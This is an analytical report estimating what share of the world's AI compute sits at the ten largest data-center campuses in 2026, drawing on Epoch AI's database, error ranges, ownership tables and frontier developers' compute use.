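The tenth-largest AI campus had 30 percent of the largest one's compute in March and 20 percent in November. Campus sizes therefore fall more slowly across the top ten than city sizes often do, since the tenth-largest city often has a tenth of the largest one's population.

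On the estimates for November, the world's 36 million H100e divide up as follows:

| Group | Compute (million H100e) | Share of world stock (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five largest campuses | 4.9 | 13 |
| Sixth to tenth | 2.2 | 6 |
| Eleventh to twentieth | 2.2 | 6 |
| Other 79 campuses in Epoch's database | 7.2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 19.3 | 54 |

The five largest campuses therefore have more compute than the next fifteen. The other 79 campuses in the database average about 90,000 H100e each, including some that are still under construction and have none.

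Some of these are tiny compared with the leaders. The smallest in Globaia's copy is a SpaceXAI cluster in Atlanta, where the company rents part of a shared building. It has 11,000 H100s, about 1,400 older A100s and 17 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has almost 130 times as much compute. CoreWeave's site in southern Norway has 51,000 H100e and 42 MW, and the Australian company Firmus has 46,000 H100e in Melbourne.

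Other sites in the tail have a lot of power but relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 170 MW campus at Horinger has about a twentieth of Colossus 2's compute. Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but less than half its compute.

More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the database, and its location is mostly unknown. Much of it is probably at the smaller and older data centers that Epoch leaves out. At the database's average of 1,050 H100e per megawatt, it would take about 185 sites of 100 MW each to hold the missing 19.3 million H100e, or more than 700 sites averaging 25 MW.

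That remainder could also include a few large campuses. Epoch thinks it is unlikely to have missed any bigger than those it has found, but acknowledges that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States. A missed campus of 500,000 H100e would displace Lake Mariner from the top ten and raise the group's share by only about half a percentage point.

### Few owners, many campuses

AI compute is much more concentrated by owner than by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips counted in that total would have been running by the end of March 2026, when the ten largest campuses had 16 percent of deployed compute. All 99 campuses in the late-November database have only about 46 percent.

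The five companies can own so much because they spread their chips over many sites. Google is the clearest example. Epoch AI ranks it as the largest owner at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, with around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Google had only one campus in the March top ten, New Albany, with 210,000 H100e, or about 4 percent of its fleet.

The June table shows 11 Google campuses running in March. Together they had about 940,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what Google owned. The rest must have been at sites that Epoch had not found or had not finished estimating, including ordinary Google data centers that opened before 2024.

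SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses, by contrast, had less than 3 percent of the world's deployed compute in March but 17 percent of the top ten's. Amazon is in between. It owned 28 percent of the top ten's compute, at New Carlisle and Madison, and those two sites appear to hold most of its Trainium2 chips, but its many Nvidia chips are elsewhere.

| Chip owner | Compute in the March top ten (H100e) | Share of the top ten (%) | Campuses |
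|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 900,000 | 28 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 580,000 | 18 | 2 |
| SpaceXAI | 560,000 | 17 | 2 |
| Meta | 490,000 | 15 | 1 |
| Not known (Nusajaya) | 280,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Oracle | 250,000 | 8 | 1 |
| Google | 210,000 | 6 | 1 |

The five big owners had 74 percent of the compute at the ten largest campuses, about the same as their share of the world stock. They also own most of the compute at smaller sites, so their dominance does not come from the largest campuses.

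By November, SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google each owned one of the six largest campuses, and each campus was in a different American state. A fire or power failure that closed Colossus 2 would take about 4 percent of the world's AI compute offline, whereas a decision by Google's management about how to use its chips could affect a quarter of it.

Amazon's New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus campuses together had 5.8 percent of the world's deployed AI compute at the end of March 2026. Three months earlier, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

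## How wrong could the estimate be?

The ten largest campuses held an estimated 16 percent of the world's deployed AI compute in March 2026, but the true share could plausibly have been from 10 to 25 percent. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the world total. Errors in the estimates for individual campuses partly cancel when the ten are added together, and one undiscovered campus would have to be very large to change the share much.

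### Errors at the ten campuses

Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimates of compute are about as accurate, each has a standard error of roughly 26 percent:

ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.26

The calculation uses 1.28 because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. It uses logarithms because an estimate is about as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low.

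The sum of ten campuses is more accurate than any one of them if the errors are independent, meaning that an overestimate at New Carlisle makes an overestimate at Prometheus no more likely. To combine independent errors, one squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. With campus sizes in thousands of H100e:

0.26 × √(690² + 490² + 370² + 3 × 280² + 250² + 3 × 210²) ≈ 300

An error of 300,000 H100e is about 9 percent of the top ten campuses' total of 3.27 million. The 90 percent range for that total is then 2.8 to 3.8 million H100e, or 14 to 19 percent of the world stock.

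Epoch AI gives its own error factors for compute, 1.3 for estimates that set a record for the world's largest campus and 1.5 for the others, which its researchers have studied less. The three largest campuses in March had all set records, and with these factors the error in the sum is again about 9 percent.

Picking the top ten campuses from uncertain estimates also tends to make their total too high, because a campus is more likely to make the list if Epoch overestimates it. Such errors can only move campuses near tenth place on or off the list, so they add at most about 2 percent to the total, or a third of a percentage point to the share.

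### The world total matters more

Epoch AI gives no error range for its March total of 20.2 million H100e. A factor of 1.5 either way is an assumption, but the uncertainty in the database's coverage suggests that it is about right. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world total on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The central estimate is about 1.5 times the lower limit, and the upper limit is about 1.7 times the central estimate. Independent errors at 99 campuses would mostly cancel, leaving the database's total uncertain by only about 7 percent. Most of the interval must therefore come from uncertainty in the world total or from errors that many campuses share.

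With a factor of 1.5, the world stock in March was between 13.5 and 30.3 million H100e. That alone puts the top-ten share between 11 and 24 percent. Adding the independent campus errors hardly widens the range:

√(0.15² + 0.41²) ≈ 0.43

e^0.43 ≈ 1.54

Here 0.15 is the logarithm of the error factor for the ten campuses and 0.41 is the logarithm of 1.5. Dividing and multiplying 16.2 percent by 1.54 gives a range of about 10 to 25 percent. Better satellite images of the ten campuses would do little to narrow this range, but better data on chip deliveries and installation times could narrow it a lot.

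The coverage interval also gives a range for the share in late November, when the top ten had about 43 percent of the compute in the database:

top-ten share = top ten's fraction of the database × coverage

The largest campuses' share is 20 percent if coverage is 46 percent, 13 percent if coverage is 30 percent, and 34 percent if coverage is 79 percent. The 34 percent figure is hard to believe if the error is all in the world total, because that total would then be only about 21 million H100e, and chip makers had already sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Coverage of 79 percent would more likely mean that Epoch had underestimated the compute at the campuses.

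### If the campuses share an error

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors at different sites are independent, because Epoch uses some of the same numbers at many sites, such as the 1.74 multiplier from chip power to IT power and the one-quarter delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the real delay were longer, many buildings would contain older chips than Epoch assumes, and its estimates of their compute would be too high.

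If the estimates for all ten campuses had the same error, the errors would not cancel, and the sum would be as uncertain as the estimate for a single campus. Together with the uncertainty in the world total, this would widen the range to between 9 and 29 percent.

A shared error that large is unlikely. Companies have published chip counts for Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and Abilene, which together had a quarter of the top ten's compute. An error in the rating of a common chip, such as Nvidia's B200, would also affect the world total, so it would partly cancel out in the share.

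A more realistic case is an error shared by Amazon's two campuses, New Carlisle and the Madison Mega Site, because Epoch's estimates for both depend on Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Together they had 900,000 H100e. The top-ten share would be 15 percent if both estimates were 1.4 times too high, and 18 percent if both were 1.4 times too low. There probably weren't enough chips for the 18 percent case, which would take nearly 1.9 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon had disclosed in early February that 1.4 million had landed, and the 900,000 H100e already correspond to about 1.35 million.

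### Errors in the opening dates

The estimate could have the dates wrong even if its chip counts are right. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its dates to be within three months of the actual date for record-setting sites and within six months for the rest. New Carlisle's expansion is dated 23 March, eight days before the snapshot. If it happened in April instead, the top-ten share in March was 15 percent.

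If every expansion in Epoch's June table happened three months later than listed, the top ten had 2.6 million H100e at the end of March, or 13 percent of the same world total. If every expansion happened three months earlier, they had 5.0 million, or 25 percent. These cases are extreme because Epoch dates most buildings separately, using images and filings for each one, so some dates should be too early and others too late.

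### Why low coverage need not distort the share

The database covered only 26 percent of deployed compute at the end of March, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the figure was still about 27 percent in July. Coverage then rose to 44 percent in mid-September and 46 percent in early December, by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because Epoch added sites that were already running.

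Liang also gave the sites' combined capacity as about 12 million H100e. If that were 27 percent of the world's deployed compute, the total would be 44 million, more than twice Epoch's figure for March. The 12 million probably includes buildings still under construction.

A database can omit three-quarters of the world's compute and still give the right top-ten share, because the world total is based on chip sales, which include chips at unlisted sites. An unlisted campus would change the top-ten total only if it were larger than the tenth campus on the list, which in March meant having more than 210,000 H100e.

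Suppose Epoch had missed three campuses of 300,000 H100e each. They would displace three campuses of 210,000, and the world total would stay the same because the sales data already include their chips:

3.27 million + 3 × (300,000 − 210,000) = 3.54 million H100e

3.54 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 17.5 percent

Larger omissions would have these effects:

| Campuses missing from the database | Top ten with them included (million H100e) | Top-ten share (%) |
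|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.27 | 16.2 |
| Three of 300,000 H100e | 3.54 | 17.5 |
| One of 700,000 H100e | 3.76 | 18.6 |
| Ten of 400,000 H100e | 4.38 | 21.7 |
| Seven of 500,000 H100e | 5.05 | 25.0 |

For the figure to reach 25 percent, Epoch would have to have missed seven campuses, each larger than any it knew about except New Carlisle.

The sites Epoch has added since June are some evidence against omissions on that scale. There are more than 40 of them, mostly smaller ones, and the six largest campuses in November were all in the June table. This evidence is weaker for campuses that are hard to recognise from above, because searches that rely on the same visual clues could all miss them.

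Epoch AI thinks its record of the world's largest data center over time is probably missing at least one data point, though that could be an expansion it didn't notice at a known campus. The table's campus of 700,000 H100e would have been the largest in the world in March, so its row shows how much missing one such campus would change the share.

### Could China have a hidden top-ten campus?

Chinese sites are harder to find because fewer permits are public, but China's supply of chips limits how large an unseen campus could be. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data-center hubs and found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger, which has about 81,000 H100e. They were Wuhu, which Epoch put at 53,000 H100e in November, and Bayin Ulanqab, at 123,000. Neither would have been close to the March top ten.

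Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March, according to the sales estimates Cottier and Bye used. A secret campus of 300,000 H100e would need about 395,000 of them, or 44 percent of those sold. It would need an even larger share of the chips delivered early enough to be running. Huawei can't easily make up the difference, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, by Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

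Regional figures support the same conclusion. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia, one of China's main data-center regions, had 277 × 10^18 operations per second of AI compute, about 17 percent of the national total. It compared this with Colossus 1, which had 280,000 H100e. The two amounts match if the regional figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. If it refers to 8-bit, the region had only 140,000 H100e. Even if 280,000 H100e had all been at one unlisted campus, the top-ten share in March would have risen only to 16.5 percent.

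Future Chinese campuses could use much more power than their compute would suggest. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. The wider project aims for about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each 950DT provides about half an H100e of compute. At that rate, 160,000 chips would provide around 80,000 H100e, even though the cluster would be among the largest known to use Huawei's chips.

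Smuggled Nvidia chips are harder to rule out, because their buyers have a reason to hide them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs customer checks or something similar to learn how buyers get around its export rules. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That would be enough for two hidden campuses of 300,000 H100e each, but only if nearly all of the chips had gone to them.

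The gap may be more serious in countries where companies can legally buy Nvidia's best chips. DayOne Nusajaya, in Malaysia, was in the March top ten with 280,000 H100e, and the owner of its chips is still unknown.

### Buildings without visible cooling and older campuses

Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans to count, but they still need backup generators and a substation. At New Carlisle, seven such buildings held about 300,000 H100e, or 43,000 each. An unlisted campus of the same design would need five buildings to pass 210,000. Five large new buildings would be hard to miss in a county that Epoch had searched, but researchers could overlook them elsewhere or mistake them for warehouses.

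Amazon is also unlikely to have had a third large Trainium2 campus in March, since New Carlisle and Madison seem to have used nearly all of the chips. A hidden campus would probably have had Nvidia chips.

The most worrying gap is older campuses, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and its June table includes less than a fifth of Google's 5 million H100e. Judging by their names, two Google entries, Council Bluffs (East) and Pryor (North), may cover only part of what Google has in each place.

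The top-ten share depends on how Google spread the other 4 million H100e. Spread over 20 campuses of 200,000 each, they would not change the share, but ten campuses of 400,000 each would raise it to nearly 22 percent. At Google Omaha's ratio of compute to power, however, a campus of 400,000 H100e needs about 480 MW, twice the IT power of Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East). Only five campuses in Epoch's late-November list were clearly larger than that. Google may well have one or two AI campuses that belong in the top ten and aren't in the database, but it is very unlikely to have ten.

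### Where one campus ends and another begins

Epoch's 10 km rule is only a guideline, so other researchers could reasonably draw campus boundaries differently. Combining nearby sites can raise the top-ten share but can't lower it, because merging keeps all of the sites' compute together and may free a place in the top ten for another campus.

In March, merging Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 would have made one campus of 560,000 H100e and opened a place in the top ten. Google's three sites around Omaha would have taken it. Omaha had 65,000 H100e, Papillion 80,000 and Council Bluffs (East) 92,000, for a total of 237,000. The new top-ten share is:

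(3.27 million + 0.237 million) ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 17.4 percent

Also combining Google's Columbus and New Albany sites would raise the estimate to 18 percent. Counting each building separately would lower it. Abilene, for example, would become two entries of about 125,000 H100e each instead of one of 250,000.

Ownership can matter as much as distance. Epoch AI's June table lists an expansion at Abilene separately, with Microsoft as the chip owner instead of Oracle. If Crusoe, the developer, operates both parts, Epoch AI's definition would also allow a single entry, because a shared operator is enough. The choice made no difference in March because the expansion had no chips running.

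### Training one model at several campuses

Training across distant campuses is a more fundamental problem for this kind of count. In one common method, each campus keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The campuses then exchange and average their updates so that the copies stay identical.

Distance itself causes little delay, since light crosses 1,000 km of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. One full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is about 2 terabytes. A link that carries 10 terabits per second would send it in 1.6 seconds. A slower link would leave chips idle unless the campuses exchanged updates less often or compressed them.

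Microsoft intends to train models across its Fairwater campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin, which are roughly 1,000 km apart. If they work as one system, a count by campus splits it in two. Together they have about 1.22 million H100e on the November estimates, which would rank them second in the world, behind Colossus 2. Counting them as one would make room for Colossus 1 in the top ten and raise the November top-ten share only from 19.6 to 20.4 percent.

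Epoch AI considers training clusters that span several campuses uncommon and says developers have demonstrated them only at smaller scales than the largest systems. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, though those sites may have been close together. Epoch also notes that a company might not use a single data center as one training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. Treating each campus as one cluster can therefore overstate or understate a cluster's size.

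If companies eventually linked most of their sites, it would make more sense to measure concentration by company than by campus. Compute would then look much more concentrated, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

### How much Epoch's entries change

Epoch's public change log, which had 404 entries by early November 2026, separates build-out (new chips starting to run) from revisions (changes to Epoch's estimate of what is there). Between 19 October and 6 November, Epoch revised its estimates of current compute at three campuses, lowering Horinger by 9 percent and Wuhu by 45 percent, and raising Abilene by 50 percent.

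The cut at Wuhu came only five days after Epoch had recorded an expansion there, from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e.

The revision at Abilene came from a delay in updating the database. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings, but Epoch's entry stayed at 509,000 H100e until 28 October, when it rose to 764,000. For several weeks the database may have been missing about 255,000 H100e, enough to lower the estimated top-ten share by about 0.7 percentage points.

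Large corrections like these are consistent with Epoch's stated accuracy. If one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, about 20 of the 99 sites have errors that large at any time. The log lists only the errors Epoch has found.

Comparing the log with the June table shows other changes. In June, Epoch expected New Carlisle to reach 820,000 H100e within days, but the log dates the increase to 19 October. The June table also listed Lake Mariner, in New York State, at 110,000 H100e by the end of May. The log puts it at 59,000 just before its expansion on 31 October.

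For eight campuses in the November top ten, there is a more recent estimate to compare with what Epoch projected in June:

| Campus | June table's latest value for November (H100e) | Later estimate (H100e) | Later ÷ June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 | 1.34 |
| Abilene | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 | 1.02 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 | 1.00 |
| Prometheus | 1,000,000 | 770,000 | 0.77 |
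| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 | 1.04 |
| Pryor (North) | 310,000 | 637,000 | 2.05 |
| Council Bluffs (East) | 160,000 | 339,000 | 2.12 |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 | 293,000 | 1.09 |

These differences come partly from revisions and partly from construction that Epoch had not foreseen. The table is also biased toward campuses that grew, because it leaves out QTS Cedar Rapids and Madison, which Epoch had expected to be in the top ten by late November.

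Comparing the two complete top tens avoids that bias. The June projections for late November total 7.4 million H100e, and the later estimates total 7.1 million. The difference is only about 5 percent, even though two of the ten campuses changed and the figure for Pryor (North) doubled. Some of the agreement is automatic because Nusajaya and Fairwater Wisconsin have the same June values in both lists, but they account for only 0.94 million H100e.

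## How much of the frontier developers' own compute sits at the largest campuses?

The ten largest known campuses held at most 42 percent of the compute that the five frontier developers used at the end of 2025. The campuses had about 2.6 million H100e, and the developers used about 6.1 million. Other customers probably used some of the campuses' compute, so the share was probably closer to 35 percent. The same ten campuses had about 16 percent of all the AI compute then running in the world.

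The share of training compute at these campuses is much harder to estimate. The final run that produces a model uses so little of a developer's compute that it could fit at any of the ten campuses or at a smaller one.

### How much compute did each developer use?

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90 percent interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
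|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's part |
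| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about the Colossus campuses |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its power capacity over time: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for rounding and other possible errors, which gives a central estimate of 1,950 MW of IT power. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. By the end of 2025 that meant about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells. A Hopper needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and a Blackwell about 2,090 watts, including their share of the servers and network:

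(1.48 × 1.00 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per MW

OpenAI's whole fleet averages slightly less, about 890 H100e per megawatt, probably because it also had older A100s. Multiplying by 1,950 MW gives 1.74 million H100e.

OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 provides a separate check. At the rental prices of the time, it implies about 1.64 million H100e, 6 percent less than the estimate from power. The gap is wider for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW was facility power, the company had only just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That would contradict the spending figures, which is one reason to think the 1.9 GW was IT power.

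The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest to Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, for an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. Anthropic's 1.4 GW would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Possible reasons are that much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year and that Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent.

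For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69 percent of it was running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the Cloud half, mainly to run Gemini models for businesses, and 57 percent of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

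3.42 million H100e × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch describes this split as "significant guesswork", and DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be between a third and two-thirds. Meta's split is about as uncertain. Epoch estimates that Meta had 1.7 million H100e running and that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about half, while the recommender systems for Facebook and Instagram used most of the rest. The lab may also have rented around 90,000 H100e from cloud companies.

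The estimate is most precise for SpaceXAI, which had about 554,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 and roughly 61,000 elsewhere. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher total, 635,000, because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running.

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the developers together used between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, and the maximum top-ten share is between 35 and 50 percent. The errors are probably not fully independent, because Epoch assumes the same delay between sale and use for Google's chips and Meta's.

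The total depends partly on what counts as a developer's own compute. Epoch includes the compute that Amazon and Google use to offer Anthropic's models to their own customers, because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models, which could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including Microsoft's compute would raise the five-developer total to about 6.6 million H100e and lower the maximum share from 42 to 40 percent.

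### Which developers used the ten largest campuses?

Epoch AI's June 2026 table of dated estimates gives this ranking for 31 December 2025:

| Campus | Compute (H100e) | Frontier developer | Use by others |
|---|---:|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 470,000 | Anthropic | Little or none |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | SpaceXAI | None assumed |
| Colossus 2 | 280,000 | SpaceXAI | None assumed |
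| Abilene | 250,000 | OpenAI | None listed |
| Madison Mega Site | 210,000 | Anthropic | Possible |
| New Albany | 210,000 | Google DeepMind | Probably other Google uses |
| Goodyear | 210,000 | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Temple | 170,000 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably recommender systems |
| Project Osmium | 150,000 | OpenAI | None listed |

Epoch's table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 because of the May 2026 rental agreement. Epoch assumes that xAI used all of both Colossus campuses until then.

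All ten campuses had a frontier developer as a known or possible user, so the maximum share counts all of their compute:

2.60 million ÷ 6.13 million ≈ 42 percent

The twenty largest campuses had about 3.4 million H100e. Leaving out Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, that is at most 55 percent of the developers' total.

The minimum is much lower, at 1.43 million H100e, or 23 percent of the total. It counts only the campuses where one developer was most clearly the main user, which are Colossus 1, Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene and Project Osmium.

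For the other five campuses, a middle estimate assumes that Anthropic used all of Madison, OpenAI used half of Fairwater Atlanta and half of Goodyear, DeepMind used 46 percent of New Albany, and Meta's lab used 52 percent of Temple. The DeepMind and Meta figures match the labs' shares of their parent companies' whole fleets. Under these assumptions, the ten campuses supplied about 2.1 million H100e to the five developers, or 35 percent of what they used.

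The result here also depends on the snapshot date. Meta's Prometheus had 92,000 H100e at the last reading of 2025 and 410,000 at the next, on 18 January. If that expansion had been running by New Year's Eve, Prometheus would have replaced Project Osmium in the top ten and raised the maximum share to about 47 percent.

The maximum differs widely between developers:

| Developer | Compute at the ten campuses, at most (H100e) | Share of the developer's compute, at most (%) |
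|---|---:|---:|
| SpaceXAI | 560,000 | 91 |
| Anthropic | 680,000 | 57 |
| OpenAI | 980,000 | 56 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 170,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 210,000 | 13 |

SpaceXAI's 91 percent partly reflects Epoch's method, which estimated the company's compute by adding a small allowance for everything else to the total for the two campuses. But SpaceX's financial filings suggest that xAI rented little compute from others, so its compute probably is concentrated in Memphis.

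Anthropic relied heavily on two Amazon campuses, New Carlisle and Madison. New Carlisle alone had nearly 40 percent of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic's use of Madison is less certain. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's Trainium compute across both sites at 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, or 42 to 59 percent of its total. At Trainium2's usual efficiency, the two campuses needed about 900 MW, or 65 percent of the 1.4 GW that OpenAI's memo gives for Anthropic's power. That is above Epoch's central estimate of 52 percent for Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power, but within Epoch's range. Anthropic may have used less of Madison than Epoch's table implies, or it may have had more power than OpenAI thought.

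The share of OpenAI's compute at the largest campuses depends mostly on how much of Microsoft's sites OpenAI uses. Abilene, the only Stargate campus that was operating, had 14 percent of OpenAI's compute. Adding Project Osmium, a Microsoft site where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user, raises the share to 23 percent. It reaches 56 percent only if every chip at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Goodyear sites is assigned to OpenAI. But Microsoft could have used part of either site for its own AI lab, which Epoch AI says works on large models, or to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud.

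Google DeepMind had by far the most dispersed compute of the five. Even if it had used every chip at the 11 Google campuses that Epoch's June table lists as running, those chips would have supplied only 59 percent of its compute.

### New tenants in 2026

A campus can change users without any construction. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. These GPUs are probably Blackwells, which would equal about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX also acquired Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Cursor's staff now develop models with SpaceXAI.

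By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis, of which SpaceXAI could still use around 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI's compute was therefore still concentrated there.

Epoch has not published developer totals for late 2026, so the 42 percent figure has no equivalent for that date. Spending shows that the totals have grown quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

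### How much of the compute trains models?

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its R&D therefore used around 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025, nearly twice what the largest campus had.

Final training runs probably took only a small part of that. If they accounted for 9.6 percent, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and chips cost the same whatever OpenAI used them for, they took on average:

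900,000 × 0.096 ≈ 86,000 H100e

That was about a third of Abilene's compute at the time. If OpenAI's final runs had taken the 22.6 percent share that Denain and Wu found for MiniMax, they would have needed about 200,000 H100e and still fit at Abilene. These are averages, and a developer could use several times as many chips for a few weeks and then none.

Applying OpenAI's figures to all five developers suggests that about 5 percent of their combined compute, or roughly 290,000 H100e, went to final runs. Fairwater Atlanta alone had more than that. The estimate is rough because developers divide their compute differently. Anthropic, for example, spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, while OpenAI's split was more even.

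More recent figures from Anthropic cover only parts of its R&D and don't include the share of compute that went to final runs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and that R&D carried out by AI used about 12 percent. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such measurements.

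What counts as part of a training run is also less clear than it used to be. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also spend significant compute on reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation, reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Regulators' totals often leave out some of this compute.

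No developer publishes where it does its final training runs. The largest campuses had 100 percent of OpenAI's 2025 final-run compute if it did all those runs at Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, but could have had almost none if it used older Microsoft sites. The range is narrower for OpenAI's R&D compute as a whole, because its 900,000 H100e could not fit on any one campus. Even if OpenAI had used Abilene and Project Osmium only for R&D, they would have supplied less than half of that compute.

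### How large a campus does one run need?

The length of a training run depends on its size, the number of chips and how much of their peak speed the developer achieves:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilisation)

For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100e at 35 percent utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.44 million seconds ≈ 17 days

The following times use the same utilisation:

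| Size of run (FLOP) | Days on 100,000 H100e | Days on 250,000 H100e | Days on 1 million H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10^26 | 17 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 251 | 100 | 25 |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic. Training in 16-bit takes about twice as long on an H100, because its peak speed is half as high.

At an illustrative rental price of $2 per H100e-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $80 million. That is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

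Past runs also used far fewer chips than the largest campuses have today. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 it rented from Oracle. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips. Epoch AI suggests Meta may never have used the whole cluster for one full run.

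### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Co-founder Jared Kaplan made the statement in an article about using measurements to pace AI development. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, repeated it on social media and added that some had used considerably less.

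The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That matters because reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without any change in its pretraining. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

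Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that its earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10^26 FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a passage by Mollick that Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger.

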